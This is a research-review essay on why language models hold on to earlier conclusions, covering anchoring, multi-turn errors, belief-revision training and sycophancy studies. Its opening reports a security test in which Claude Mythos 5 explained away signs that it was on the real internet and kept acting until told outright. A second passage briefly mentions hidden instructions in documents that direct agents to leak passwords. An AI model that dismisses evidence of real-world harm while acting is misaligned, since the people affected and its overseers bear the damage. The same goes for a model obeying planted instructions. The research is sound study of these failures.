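Instructions can also produce false beliefs. In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of security tests in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence of this, which it called "biased reasoning". One model eventually recognised its mistake and stopped. Another, Claude Mythos 5, mostly explained the evidence away, treating signs of a real network as evidence that the simulation was elaborate.

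To test whether Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, the investigators showed each piece to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of real systems. In the original test, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such a sign in about 1% of its steps, attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the other 27%.

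The comparison isn't quite even, because the copies answered a direct question while the original was commenting on its work as it went. But they all had the same weights, so Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence for what it was, and something about the history in its context kept it from doing so.

It is less certain whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to believe this, but later said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude wrote. When asked whether its actions might be doing real harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% when it was promised privacy. When the investigators replayed one moment with clearer signs that the network was real, the share of replies noting that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model's actions hardly changed. It gave up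 its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system it was dealing with was on the public internet.

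## Why do models keep to conclusions they reached earlier in the same conversation?

In Anthropic's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 got the idea that it was in a simulation from its instructions and its own running commentary, not from training, but the idea was still hard to dislodge.

The second of the four predictions is that models should readily give up conclusions they reached earlier in the conversation. If models are stubborn because their weights are frozen, they shouldn't cling to conclusions that were never in the weights. In experiments they often do, although in the same experiments they also drop good answers too easily.

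### When a model can see its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave models a geography quiz. A typical question asked whether the latitude of a place called Ban Pa Sak was 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recorded the model's answer and the probability it gave to that answer. Then they asked again, this time with advice from a second model whose accuracy they put at anything from 50% to 100%. (There was no second model. The researchers made up its advice, so that it agreed, disagreed or was missing.)

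In half the trials, the model's first answer was visible when it made its final choice. In the other half, the researchers replaced the answer with "xx". Psychologists can't run this experiment on people, because people remember what they just said.

Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when it couldn't see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. When the adviser disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the model could see its first answer and received no advice, it never changed it. The weights, questions and advice were the same in each comparison, so the difference came from a single letter in the context, the model's first answer.

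Seeing the answer also made the model more confident in it. When the model received no advice, its confidence should have stayed the same. It barely changed when the answer was hidden, but rose by about 21 percentage points when the answer was visible. Seeing the answer gave the model no new evidence, because the answer came from the same weights and the same question that the model still had.

Models learn the latitudes of real cities in training, so a defender of the frozen-weights explanation could say that the weights made those answers hard to change. Kumaran and colleagues ruled this out with another version of the experiment. They invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them into the context with their latitudes, so the weights could not have contained the answers. Gemma changed its mind in 33.2% of trials when its answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible, a bias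 about as large as for real cities. A belief formed entirely from the context was about as hard to change as one that drew on training, which is the opposite of the second prediction.

GPT-4o and o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, also kept to their earlier answers when they could see them. A statistical model fitted to Gemma's answers on obscure trivia also predicted how Gemma behaved on mathematics problems, so the pattern isn't limited to geography. But all of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a multiple-choice quiz is very different from an open argument.

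### Too much weight on disagreement

The same experiment found a fault in the other direction. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. By Bayes' rule, the probability of b should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38,

or 63%. The model should lose some confidence and keep its answer. But with its first answer hidden, Gemma's response to disagreement was on average 2.58 times as large as the ideal. A drop that much bigger would take it from 80% to 37%, and it would switch. Its response to agreement was only about 1.1 times the ideal.

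An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss, so Gemma should ignore it. But when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched its answer more often than not if its initial confidence was below about 77%, and abruptly stopped switching above that threshold. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, the threshold was 96%.

Kumaran and colleagues found that models overrate information that contradicts what their weights contain, "just the opposite" of the resistance one might have expected. They suggest that post-training on human ratings may make models too deferential. They think ordinary sycophancy doesn't quite explain the result, because a sycophantic model would overrate agreement as well.

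When the first answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, the two faults partly cancelled. Gemma was only about 9 points too confident in its first answer, whereas it was 30 points too doubtful when the answer was hidden. A model can therefore look fairly balanced without weighing evidence well, and a small change in the conversation can make it too confident or too doubtful. This may be why users complain both that chatbots refuse to change their minds and that they give in at the first objection.

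### Wrong turns early in a conversation

People rarely put everything a model needs into their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts models' performance. They took test problems that models usually solve and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first says that a friend has sold his home and asks how much profit he made. The figures come in later messages, so a model that answers straight away has to guess.

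Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Performance fell by 39% on average, even though each conversation was scored on its best attempt. Models did much better when the user sent all the pieces together as a list, so information lost in the splitting doesn't fully explain the drop.

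The researchers repeated each conversation ten times to see what had gone wrong. They used the 90th percentile of the scores to measure a model's aptitude, or how well it does in its best runs, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles to measure its unreliability. In split conversations, aptitude fell by 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still solve the problem, but their results varied much more from run to run. Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to offer full solutions too soon, fill in missing details with wrong assumptions, and then rely on those earlier attempts when they received the real details.

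*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 preprint, reports that the strongest models it tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5, lost about as much performance in multi-turn conversations as small models did. Giving models more computing time for each answer did not solve the problem either.

The simulated users only added details and never took anything back. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested corrections, where the user states a whole problem with some wrong numbers and then corrects them one by one. In an example from the paper, the model suggests that a user in a hurry hail a ride. When the user then changes the budget, the model sticks with the ride and suggests finding someone to share it, even though that would take extra time.

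Chen and colleagues call this contextual inertia, the tendency to hold on to earlier reasoning even after new information has made it obsolete. They collected wrong final answers to problems that the model could usually solve from a single complete message, and used GPT-4o to classify the source of each error. It attributed between 70% and 90% of the errors to the model's earlier replies rather than to a new mistake in the final answer. GPT-4o also rated how closely each final answer followed the reply before it. Most followed it closely, to about the same degree whether the final answer was right or wrong.

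This is good evidence that the models didn't distinguish earlier work worth keeping from earlier work worth discarding. It doesn't show that they ignored corrections altogether, although the paper's summary says they did. The four small models in the main tests still reached the right final answer on 59% to 81% of the mathematics problems with corrections. Those scores were higher than their scores on mathematics problems where the user added information piece by piece.

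Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attributing the drop to a mismatch of intent between user and model. If a model misjudges what the user wants, some of its apparent inertia may be misunderstanding, which more evidence about the facts would not correct. Whatever the cause, the problem appears in more than one set of tests. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* also reports large drops across several families of models when users revise or redirect a request midway.

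### Do models learn from a long run of experience?

A quiz or a short chat gives a model little chance to build up beliefs of its own. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, designed a test in which an agent works through a long series of related tasks and should get better as it goes. An agent here is a model that can act, for instance by running commands. The test has six parts:

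- fixing 19 bugs in two software projects;
- working out from 90 radio scans which channels are in use, including those whose transmitters are silent at the moment;
- estimating patients' survival from 20 sets of data on a fictional disease;
- answering 40 questions about an unfamiliar database;
- playing 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed, exploitable habits;
- making 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture retailer.

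Each part has a hidden structure that no model could know from training, such as how a poker opponent bets. A strong model might still do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice. In one run it kept its past experience, and in the other it started each task afresh. The gain on a task is the reward with experience minus the reward without it. To compare different kinds of task, they divide the average gain by the largest gain that was possible:

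normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without).

In the database part, an agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. Its reward is 1 minus the fraction of those queries it used if the answer is right, and 0 if the answer is wrong. Suppose an agent that knows the database needs one query to count the verified purchases of electronics, and one that doesn't needs three. Their rewards are 14/15 and 12/15, so the gain is 2/15. The maximum reward is 1, so the second agent could have gained at most 3/15, and the normalised gain is two thirds.

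### The database that changed

The database holds Amazon product reviews, and its designers deliberately made it hard to use. Column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions quickly.

After question 20, the designers alter the database. They add a new column with up-to-date electronics prices but leave the old column in place, so an old query can still run without error and return an outdated price. They split the dates of the instrument reviews into years and months and delete 30% of the original entries. They also rename one table as a leftover, remove some of its rows and put a new table in its place. The agent learned everything it knew about the old layout during the test, so frozen weights can't be keeping that knowledge in place.

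Asawa and colleagues report that the systems commonly held rigidly to early, incorrect beliefs and struggled to update them, despite feedback that their answers were wrong. In an interview, Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Asawa added that models had trouble even when told outright that the database had changed. They would also fix on an early signal that seemed meaningful but wasn't, and then rely on it too heavily. (Snorkel AI is a company that helped to build the benchmark.)

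The rigidity had limits, since every system scored higher on the database part with its experience than without it, even though half the questions came after the change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best result running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaging 0.551 per question with experience and 0.205 without, a normalised gain of 43.6%.

Experience did more harm in poker, where the opponent changes from time to time and earlier opponents sometimes return. Over the 120 hands, Sonnet 4.6 won about 115 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) with a notepad, and about 317 when it started every hand afresh with no notes. Five of the twelve systems did worse at poker with experience than without it.

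### Leaning too hard on the latest result

One of the failures that Asawa and colleagues print in detail shows a different problem. An agent in the furniture task gave recent results more weight than what it knew about long-term demand. It decided that it had forecast too many sales in New York and flattened its forecast for a king-size bed frame to about 228 a year through 2039. When its overall score then slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it concluded that it had gone too low and forecast growth of 16% a year. This raised its forecast from 228 to 321 for 2036 and from 228 to 499 for 2039.

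In the survival task, an agent reached the fifteenth set of data and found that 28 of the 36 patient groups depended on details that set didn't include, such as family history. It had seen those details in earlier studies, but it decided that the groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same three survival figures. It scored 0.005, and the average maximum was 0.162. The agent failed because it didn't see that evidence it already had was relevant, not because it was defending a belief.

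Systems with fixed weights can be rigid, overreact or fail to use old evidence. None of the systems in the benchmark updated its weights during the test, so the benchmark can't show whether updating them would have helped.

### Plain context against memory systems

The best system had a normalised gain of 25.4%, only about a quarter of the improvement available. It was Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, the simplest kind of system. Software designed to manage memory generally did no better. The table compares the paper's figures with the leaderboard that Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page showed in late November 2026.

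| System | Model | Gain in the paper (%) | Gain on the leaderboard (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | $14 |
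| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |

Mem0 extracts facts at each step and later retrieves the ten that seem most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook that it revises after every task. With GPT-5.4, ACE cost more than three times as much as plain context and produced less than half the gain.

Plain context does not always clearly beat dedicated memory, though. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched plain context on gain in the paper and is ahead on the newer leaderboard, although its total reward is still lower. The margin of error on GPT-5.4's plain-context result was also large, at ±9.1 points.

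Asawa and colleagues separated the gain systems made on the first task after a change, when they had only old experience to go on, from the gain they made later, once they had feedback on the new situation. GPT-5.4 with plain context made almost all of its gain later, so it adapted to each situation but carried little over to the next.

The leaderboard still lists no model newer than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7, so it provides little evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Asawa said in June that Anthropic had used the benchmark to show its newer Fable model outperforming Opus and Sonnet when it managed its own memory. His interviewer, Snorkel AI's co-founder Vincent Sunn Chen, said Anthropic had attributed this partly to the model distilling general rules. Asawa expected the brittle failures of systems that manage their own context to be fixed during 2026.

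### Favouring one's own words

Models may keep to earlier conclusions partly because they favour their own statements. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by telling Gemma that the visible first answer had come from a different model of similar size. The bias towards the first answer disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemma should have given the answer more weight when it was attributed to another model, because only then would it have been new evidence.

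Gemma did more than copy its earlier answer. In a further test, the researchers asked it which of two numbers is even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned these inserted answers in 74.5% of trials but its own answers in only 8.8%, so it must have been reading the question again. It could reject an answer it had supposedly given when the mistake was obvious, which suggests that the bias does the most harm when a model is unsure.

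In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked in the attention layers for signs that models imitate themselves. They found that when a model writes the tenth token of a reply, for example, it attends unusually strongly to tokens around the tenth position in its previous replies. They think models treat their own past replies as examples to follow. If so, the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples also leads it to repeat itself. Attention patterns alone can't prove this, since a model may attend to a passage without being influenced by it.

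### Committing too early

A model's preference for its own words would do little harm if the model waited until it had enough information before taking a position. Laban's results suggest that models often don't wait. Chen and colleagues compared two remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One, which Ming Li proposed in 2025, trains a model to hold off answering while it is uncertain. The other, their own, rewards a model for replying as it would have if it had received all the information in one message.

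Each model's score is its performance in split conversations divided by its performance on complete messages, so 1 would mean that splitting did no harm. The untrained model scored 0.55, the model that had learned to wait 0.76, and the model that had learned to set aside its earlier answers 0.74. Telling this last model to wait as well raised its score only to 0.77. Avoiding a premature answer and being able to drop one seem to prevent much the same harm, as one would expect if the harm comes from answering too early and then keeping to that answer.

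People also tend to stick to conclusions they have already reached. In an experiment that Kumaran and colleagues describe, volunteers first judged which way a field of moving dots was drifting overall, then estimated its exact direction, and their estimates were strongly biased towards the choice they had just made. One explanation is that committing to a single view takes less effort than keeping every possibility in mind. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the confidence models express in words reflects their readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that it is right. A user who asks a model how sure it is may therefore learn more about how committed it is to its answer than about how good its evidence was.

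### Losing evidence in a long context

The remaining possible explanation is dilution. Attention shares add up to 1, so as a conversation grows, each old message has to share that total with more text. Wan and colleagues found that the share going to the model's own replies rose steadily with the length of the context, while the total share going to the user's messages stayed about the same. They take this as evidence for imitation over simple dilution, but a constant total still means a smaller average share for each user message as the number of messages grows. If the user's messages receive 20% in total, the average falls from 10% per message with two messages to 1% with twenty.

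Deleting history often helped. Wan and colleagues tested agents in eight settings, including mazes, games and web shopping. When they cut the history back to the latest round each time it reached twelve rounds, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 54.4 to 68.9, and its maze score rose from 39 to 83. Adding summaries of the deleted rounds barely changed the average, which suggests that the benefit came from removing old text. But GPT-4o-mini did better in a simulated household with its full history, scoring 62.0 against 54.5 with the shortened one.

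Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in short conversations. Laban and colleagues saw performance drop in conversations of only two turns, and Kumaran's quiz fits on half a page. Long contexts probably make an existing tendency worse.

A user stuck in an argument with a chatbot can try putting the facts in one message and starting a new conversation. This removes the model's earlier answers and most of the surrounding text. It won't fix an error that comes from training, like the persistent ones in Tran's trivia experiment, so it is a rough test of whether the model kept to its answer because of the earlier conversation or because of its training.

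A model's habit of favouring its own words must be in its weights, since the weights determine how it uses its context. A defender of the frozen-weights explanation could point to this, but a habit of handling evidence badly is different from a stored belief, and a developer can change it before release. Chen and colleagues' training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on mathematics problems with corrections from 67% to 82%. The trained models' final answers still followed the earlier replies closely when those replies were good, and departed from them more often when they were bad.

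## Can a model be trained to revise its beliefs better and then be frozen?

If models are stubborn because their weights are frozen, extra training shouldn't help once the weights are frozen again. Several groups have tested this third prediction directly. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained a small model to handle corrections better, then tested it with its weights frozen.

### When to update and when to stay put

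*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark that tests whether a model changes its beliefs when the evidence changes, keeps them when it doesn't, and ignores anything that isn't evidence. A model that gives in to every message does badly because it abandons beliefs it should have kept.

In one task, Rule Discovery, the model receives a list of possible rules. It then sees groups of three numbers, each labelled YES if it fits a hidden rule and NO if it doesn't. After each message it has to list every rule that is still possible. Suppose the list has three rules: the numbers rise, they add up to more than 10, and the largest and smallest differ by at most 5.

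- (2, 3, 4) gets a YES. These numbers add up to only 9, which rules out the sum rule.
- (1, 4, 9) gets a YES. The largest and smallest differ by 8, so only the rising rule is left.
- (3, 5, 6) gets a YES. It fits the rising rule, so the model's answer should stay the same.
- A professor declares that the sum rule is correct. This is noise, and the answer should still stay the same.
- A correction arrives: the label for (1, 4, 9) should have been NO. That rules out the rising rule and brings back the difference rule.

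In the other task, Circuit Diagnosis, instrument readings narrow down the possible faults in a circuit, such as a dead battery or an open switch. In both tasks a program works out the right answer after every message. The hidden rule or fault exists only in the puzzle, so a mistake can't come from an outdated fact in the weights.

Each model attempts a problem three times and fails it if any attempt goes wrong, so a model that went wrong in 20% of independent attempts would fail 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, failed.

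| Version | Rules: keep | Rules: update | Rules: ignore noise | Circuits: keep | Circuits: update | Circuits: ignore noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| Original with instructions | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| Trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

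The instructions told the model to keep track of the valid evidence, recheck every candidate and restore old candidates after a correction. They made little difference or made results worse, except on noise in the circuit task. Instructions worked far better in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, perhaps because those instructions only told a model which source to trust. The instructions here described a procedure that the model couldn't carry out reliably.

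Reinforcement learning worked much better. The reward for each answer was

(candidates in both the model's list and the correct list) / (candidates in either list).

If only the difference rule is possible and the model lists both that rule and the rising rule, it earns one half. Xu and colleagues rewarded the model for keeping and updating beliefs, and it became much better at ignoring noise even though they never showed it any during training. Across the two models they trained, failures fell by 70.9% on average, while scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge hardly changed.

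The weights were fixed during these tests, just as they had been before the extra training. The hidden rules and faults also differed from those in training, so the models can't have succeeded by memorising answers. This result contradicts the third prediction.

Xu and colleagues then measured the average difference between the trained and original models' activations, and added it to the original model's activations. This cut failures by 46.1% on average without changing any weights. The original weights could therefore support much better belief revision than the model normally showed, although the researchers needed the trained model to find out what to add.

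### Learning to update like a Bayesian

In BeliefTrack, evidence either rules out a candidate or leaves it in place. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where the model has to stay uncertain for longer. The model acts as a travel assistant for a simulated user who cares, to varying degrees, about a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted.

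An ideal assistant starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice the user makes. If the user picks a direct flight for $750 over a two-stop flight for $100, they might dislike stops, want a short journey or even prefer expensive flights. The assistant keeps these possibilities open until later choices distinguish them. It recommends the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

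Most language models hardly improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B improved most, from 45% to 58%, while human volunteers went from 39% to 47%. Neither 30 rounds of evidence nor a request to reason step by step helped the models much. Two of the researchers, van Steenkiste and Linzen, explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (2026) that models often fall back on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest option.

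Qiu and colleagues trained copies of three small models in two ways. Some copies learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. Others learned from the ideal Bayesian assistant, whose early recommendations were often wrong. After five rounds, the Gemma copy trained on correct answers scored 61%, and the one trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations scored 76%.

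Both copies started with the same weights, trained on the same kind of conversation and had fixed weights during the test, so they differed only in what the training had taught them. Qiu and colleagues had expected the guesses to be more useful because they show a learner how to stay uncertain and adjust as evidence comes in.

The skill carried over to other tasks. On hotel recommendations, the Bayesian-trained Gemma scored 66%, compared with 37% for the original. In a web shopping task with real products, it scored 73%, compared with the original's 54%. When 500 people chose flights in place of the simulated users, the original models did well from the start because people's preferences are fairly predictable, but only the trained models improved with more evidence.

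### Accepting good arguments and resisting bad ones

Nobody argues with the assistant about flights, but an earlier experiment trained models on disagreements (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*). Two small models debated trivia questions, and the researchers generated several possible replies at each turn, so each debate branched like a tree. A reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message.

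They trained one version only to resist wrong answers, one only to accept right answers, and one to do both equally. In half the test cases, the model had given a right answer and then heard an argument for a wrong one. In the other half, it had given a wrong answer and then heard an argument for the right one. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B ended up with the right answer.

| Extra training | Started right (%) | Started wrong (%) | Overall (%) |
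|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Resist only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Accept only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training a model only to resist made it extremely stubborn. Some of these copies also learned to refuse to answer, which lowered their scores further. The trade-off is clearer in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Resistance training raised its score from 27.1% to 54.7% when it started with the right answer, but lowered it from 59.2% to 19.4% when it started with a wrong one. Balanced training improved both scores. All these versions were frozen, yet some had become more stubborn and others less.

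Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made the balanced 8-billion-parameter model switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and the alternative predicted its decision about 96% of the time, while how confident either side sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to compare the two answers using its own probabilities, which works well on trivia but is less useful when the truth is something it considers very unlikely.

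Later work found the same danger in training against sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested small models on questions they had got wrong. A simulated user gave the right answer and added "I am not sure". Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. A reinforcement learning method that developed the models' reasoning raised the range to 64.8–79.6%, and the models still resisted sycophancy well.

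In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) used a larger commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set up conversations in which a teacher model that could see the solution to a mathematics problem gave a student model hints without revealing the answer. The student earned a reward only if it eventually got the answer right.

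The original Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes stuck to wrong answers after being corrected, as frustrated users describe. When the teacher pointed out where it had probably gone wrong on one hard equation, its reasoning included the words "I think I should stick with my answer", and it repeated the answer exactly. After a more detailed correction, it gave the same answer again, this time without any reasoning. The trained version tried the hints it received and solved the problem on its third attempt.

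The model trained only on mathematics, but it also got better at using hints on language puzzles, where its score rose from 42% to 56%. Without a teacher, its maze score rose from 75% to 87.5%. Across three new kinds of task with hints, the original model and a copy given ordinary reinforcement learning, with one attempt at each problem, both averaged 31.9%, while the copy that had practised using hints averaged 38.9%. However, that copy's score on a code-editing test fell from 21.3% to 18.7%.

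The teacher always knew the solution, so the student may have learned to trust criticism too much. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes how a model trained on arithmetic problems where the user's answer is always right learns to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones. Klissarov and colleagues' student had to solve the problem, not just agree, which should reduce the risk. They acknowledge that their method could encourage sycophancy and leave that question for further study.

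### Training that could cause stubbornness

Training a model only on examples of resistance can clearly make it stubborn. It is harder to tell how much normal post-training does this, because developers rarely publish enough to separate the effects of its parts.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three small open models before and after post-training. They inserted a false sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and checked whether the model's answer followed it. Llama-3.2-3B's answer followed the sentence 67.5% of the time before post-training and 26.3% afterwards, and the other two models changed by similar amounts. But when a longer passage added that Messi had been drafted into the NBA, Llama's answer followed it 98.3% of the time before post-training and 95.4% afterwards.

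Before and after post-training, mostly the same attention heads determined whether the models answered from memory or from the context. Post-training changed how strongly those heads affected the answer. Pandere and colleagues consider the new scepticism reasonable, because a short, unsupported claim that contradicts a well-known fact is usually false.

A true report of recent news can look just like such a claim to a model whose training data is older than the news. This might contribute to denials like Gemini 3's, but that link is a conjecture because the experiment used only false claims about settled facts. The effect may also be weaker in larger models, since most of the larger models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment followed a single false sentence almost every time.

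Rewards for confident answers are another suspect. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it, and finds that post-training changes the firmness far more. Suppose a claim lowers the log odds of a model's answer by 2:

- A model that starts at 1 (73% confident) falls to −1 (27%) and changes its answer.
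- A model that starts at 3 (95% confident) falls to 1 (73%) and keeps it.

Both models respond equally to the claim, but only the more confident one looks stubborn. Developers could plausibly produce this kind of stubbornness by rewarding models for sounding sure or for committing to one answer, without making them less responsive to evidence. However, the paper compares stages of training and doesn't isolate a reward for confidence.

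Efforts to reduce sycophancy could have a similar effect. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model on pairs of questions that are identical except that, in one version, the user says they like a wrong answer. The model learns to answer both versions as it would answer the plain question. Because the user's preferred answer is always wrong, a model could do well by learning to ignore users' opinions altogether. The tests measured how often the model picked a user's suggestion and how accurate it was when there wasn't one, but not whether it would still accept a good correction.

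*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when a user endorses it and when a supposedly reliable outside source does. Models that adopted users' positions more often also tended to adopt the source's more often, so a lower sycophancy score may partly reflect a general reluctance to update. The experiments reduced sycophancy through instructions and changes to activations, not training. Lee also found that steering a model's activations away from sycophancy can suppress useful self-correction. The size of this effect depends on how much the model is allowed to write.

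Developers also train models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, such as a web page that tells an AI agent to send someone a password. A model might overgeneralise from this and learn to distrust the information in documents as well as the instructions. So far this is only a guess. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) shows that reasoning models can misjudge an instruction's source or authority, but it studies whether models obey instructions, not whether they believe evidence.

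Training might even accidentally teach models to neglect what users tell them. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three common training sets required a model to use information the user had supplied, and hypothesizes that models therefore learn to give users' text too little weight. Labelling the examples that did depend on such information improved performance on tasks that need it. This supports the hypothesis, but most of those tasks involved finding or using information in a text, not changing an opinion.

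### When reasoning models override the question

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can be stubborn. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In one, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporarily infertile and calculated the Fibonacci sequence anyway. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and a model treated the statement as a typo.

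To separate stubbornness from misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues counted only the attempts in which the model's early reasoning showed that it had understood the conditions. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B got 74.3% of these attempts right with its reasoning mode off and 38.3% with it on. It understood the conditions more often with reasoning on, so the drop came from errors it made after understanding them. Both modes use the same frozen weights. The longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to return to the familiar problem.

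Cutting the reasoning short raised the score on altered competition problems from 33% to 54%, but lowered it on the original versions from 75% to 31%. Reasoning hardly affected some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored about 70% on the puzzles either way.

Jang and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning, but say they didn't identify which part of it is responsible. Their test, which used models from early 2025, also concerns the conditions of a problem rather than evidence against a belief. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, which compares models with ideal strategies for gathering and using evidence, found that long reasoning had the opposite effect on belief revision itself, greatly improving how well models combined evidence. Reasoning seems to help a model weigh evidence it treats as relevant, but it can also help the model explain away an unusual condition.

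### Frozen models compared

Xu and colleagues also gave 135 rule problems with added noise to three frontier models. Qwen3.5-Plus made errors on 46.7%, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 31.9% and GPT-5.2 on 20.0%. Klissarov and colleagues found that GPT-5 generally gained more from a teacher's hints than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, even on a set of hard mathematics problems where the two models' first attempts were almost equally good.

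All of these models were frozen, so freezing can't explain why some revised their answers better than others. These comparisons don't identify the cause, because the models differ in size, data and training methods. The before-and-after experiments are better evidence of the cause, because they start with the same model and change only its training. Freezing may still limit every model to some extent, and all of them might do better if their weights could change.

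### Did the models only learn the test?

A sceptic could reply that the trained models learned to do well in a particular kind of exercise. BeliefTrack gives a model a complete list of possibilities and clearly marks corrections, which real users seldom do. Transfer between its tasks was also uneven. After training on circuits, the older Qwen2.5-7B still failed 74% of the problems that required updating beliefs about rules, down from 98%.

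The other transfer results are harder to explain this way. A model that had learned only a format for recommending flights would probably not have improved at shopping, and one that had learned only to follow hints in mathematics shouldn't have improved at mazes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on trivia debates, then tested it on separate sets of questions where an opponent argued for misinformation over several rounds. Balanced training reduced how often it adopted the misinformation from 60.8% to 22.7%.

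Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked inside the flight-recommendation models to see whether training had changed more than their answers. From the middle layers of the Bayesian-trained Gemma, they could read off an approximation of the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to each preference. They found no sign of these probabilities in the original model, and found them less clearly in the copy trained on correct answers. Changing the order of the evidence didn't significantly affect the trained models' accuracy, just as it wouldn't affect an ideal Bayesian's.

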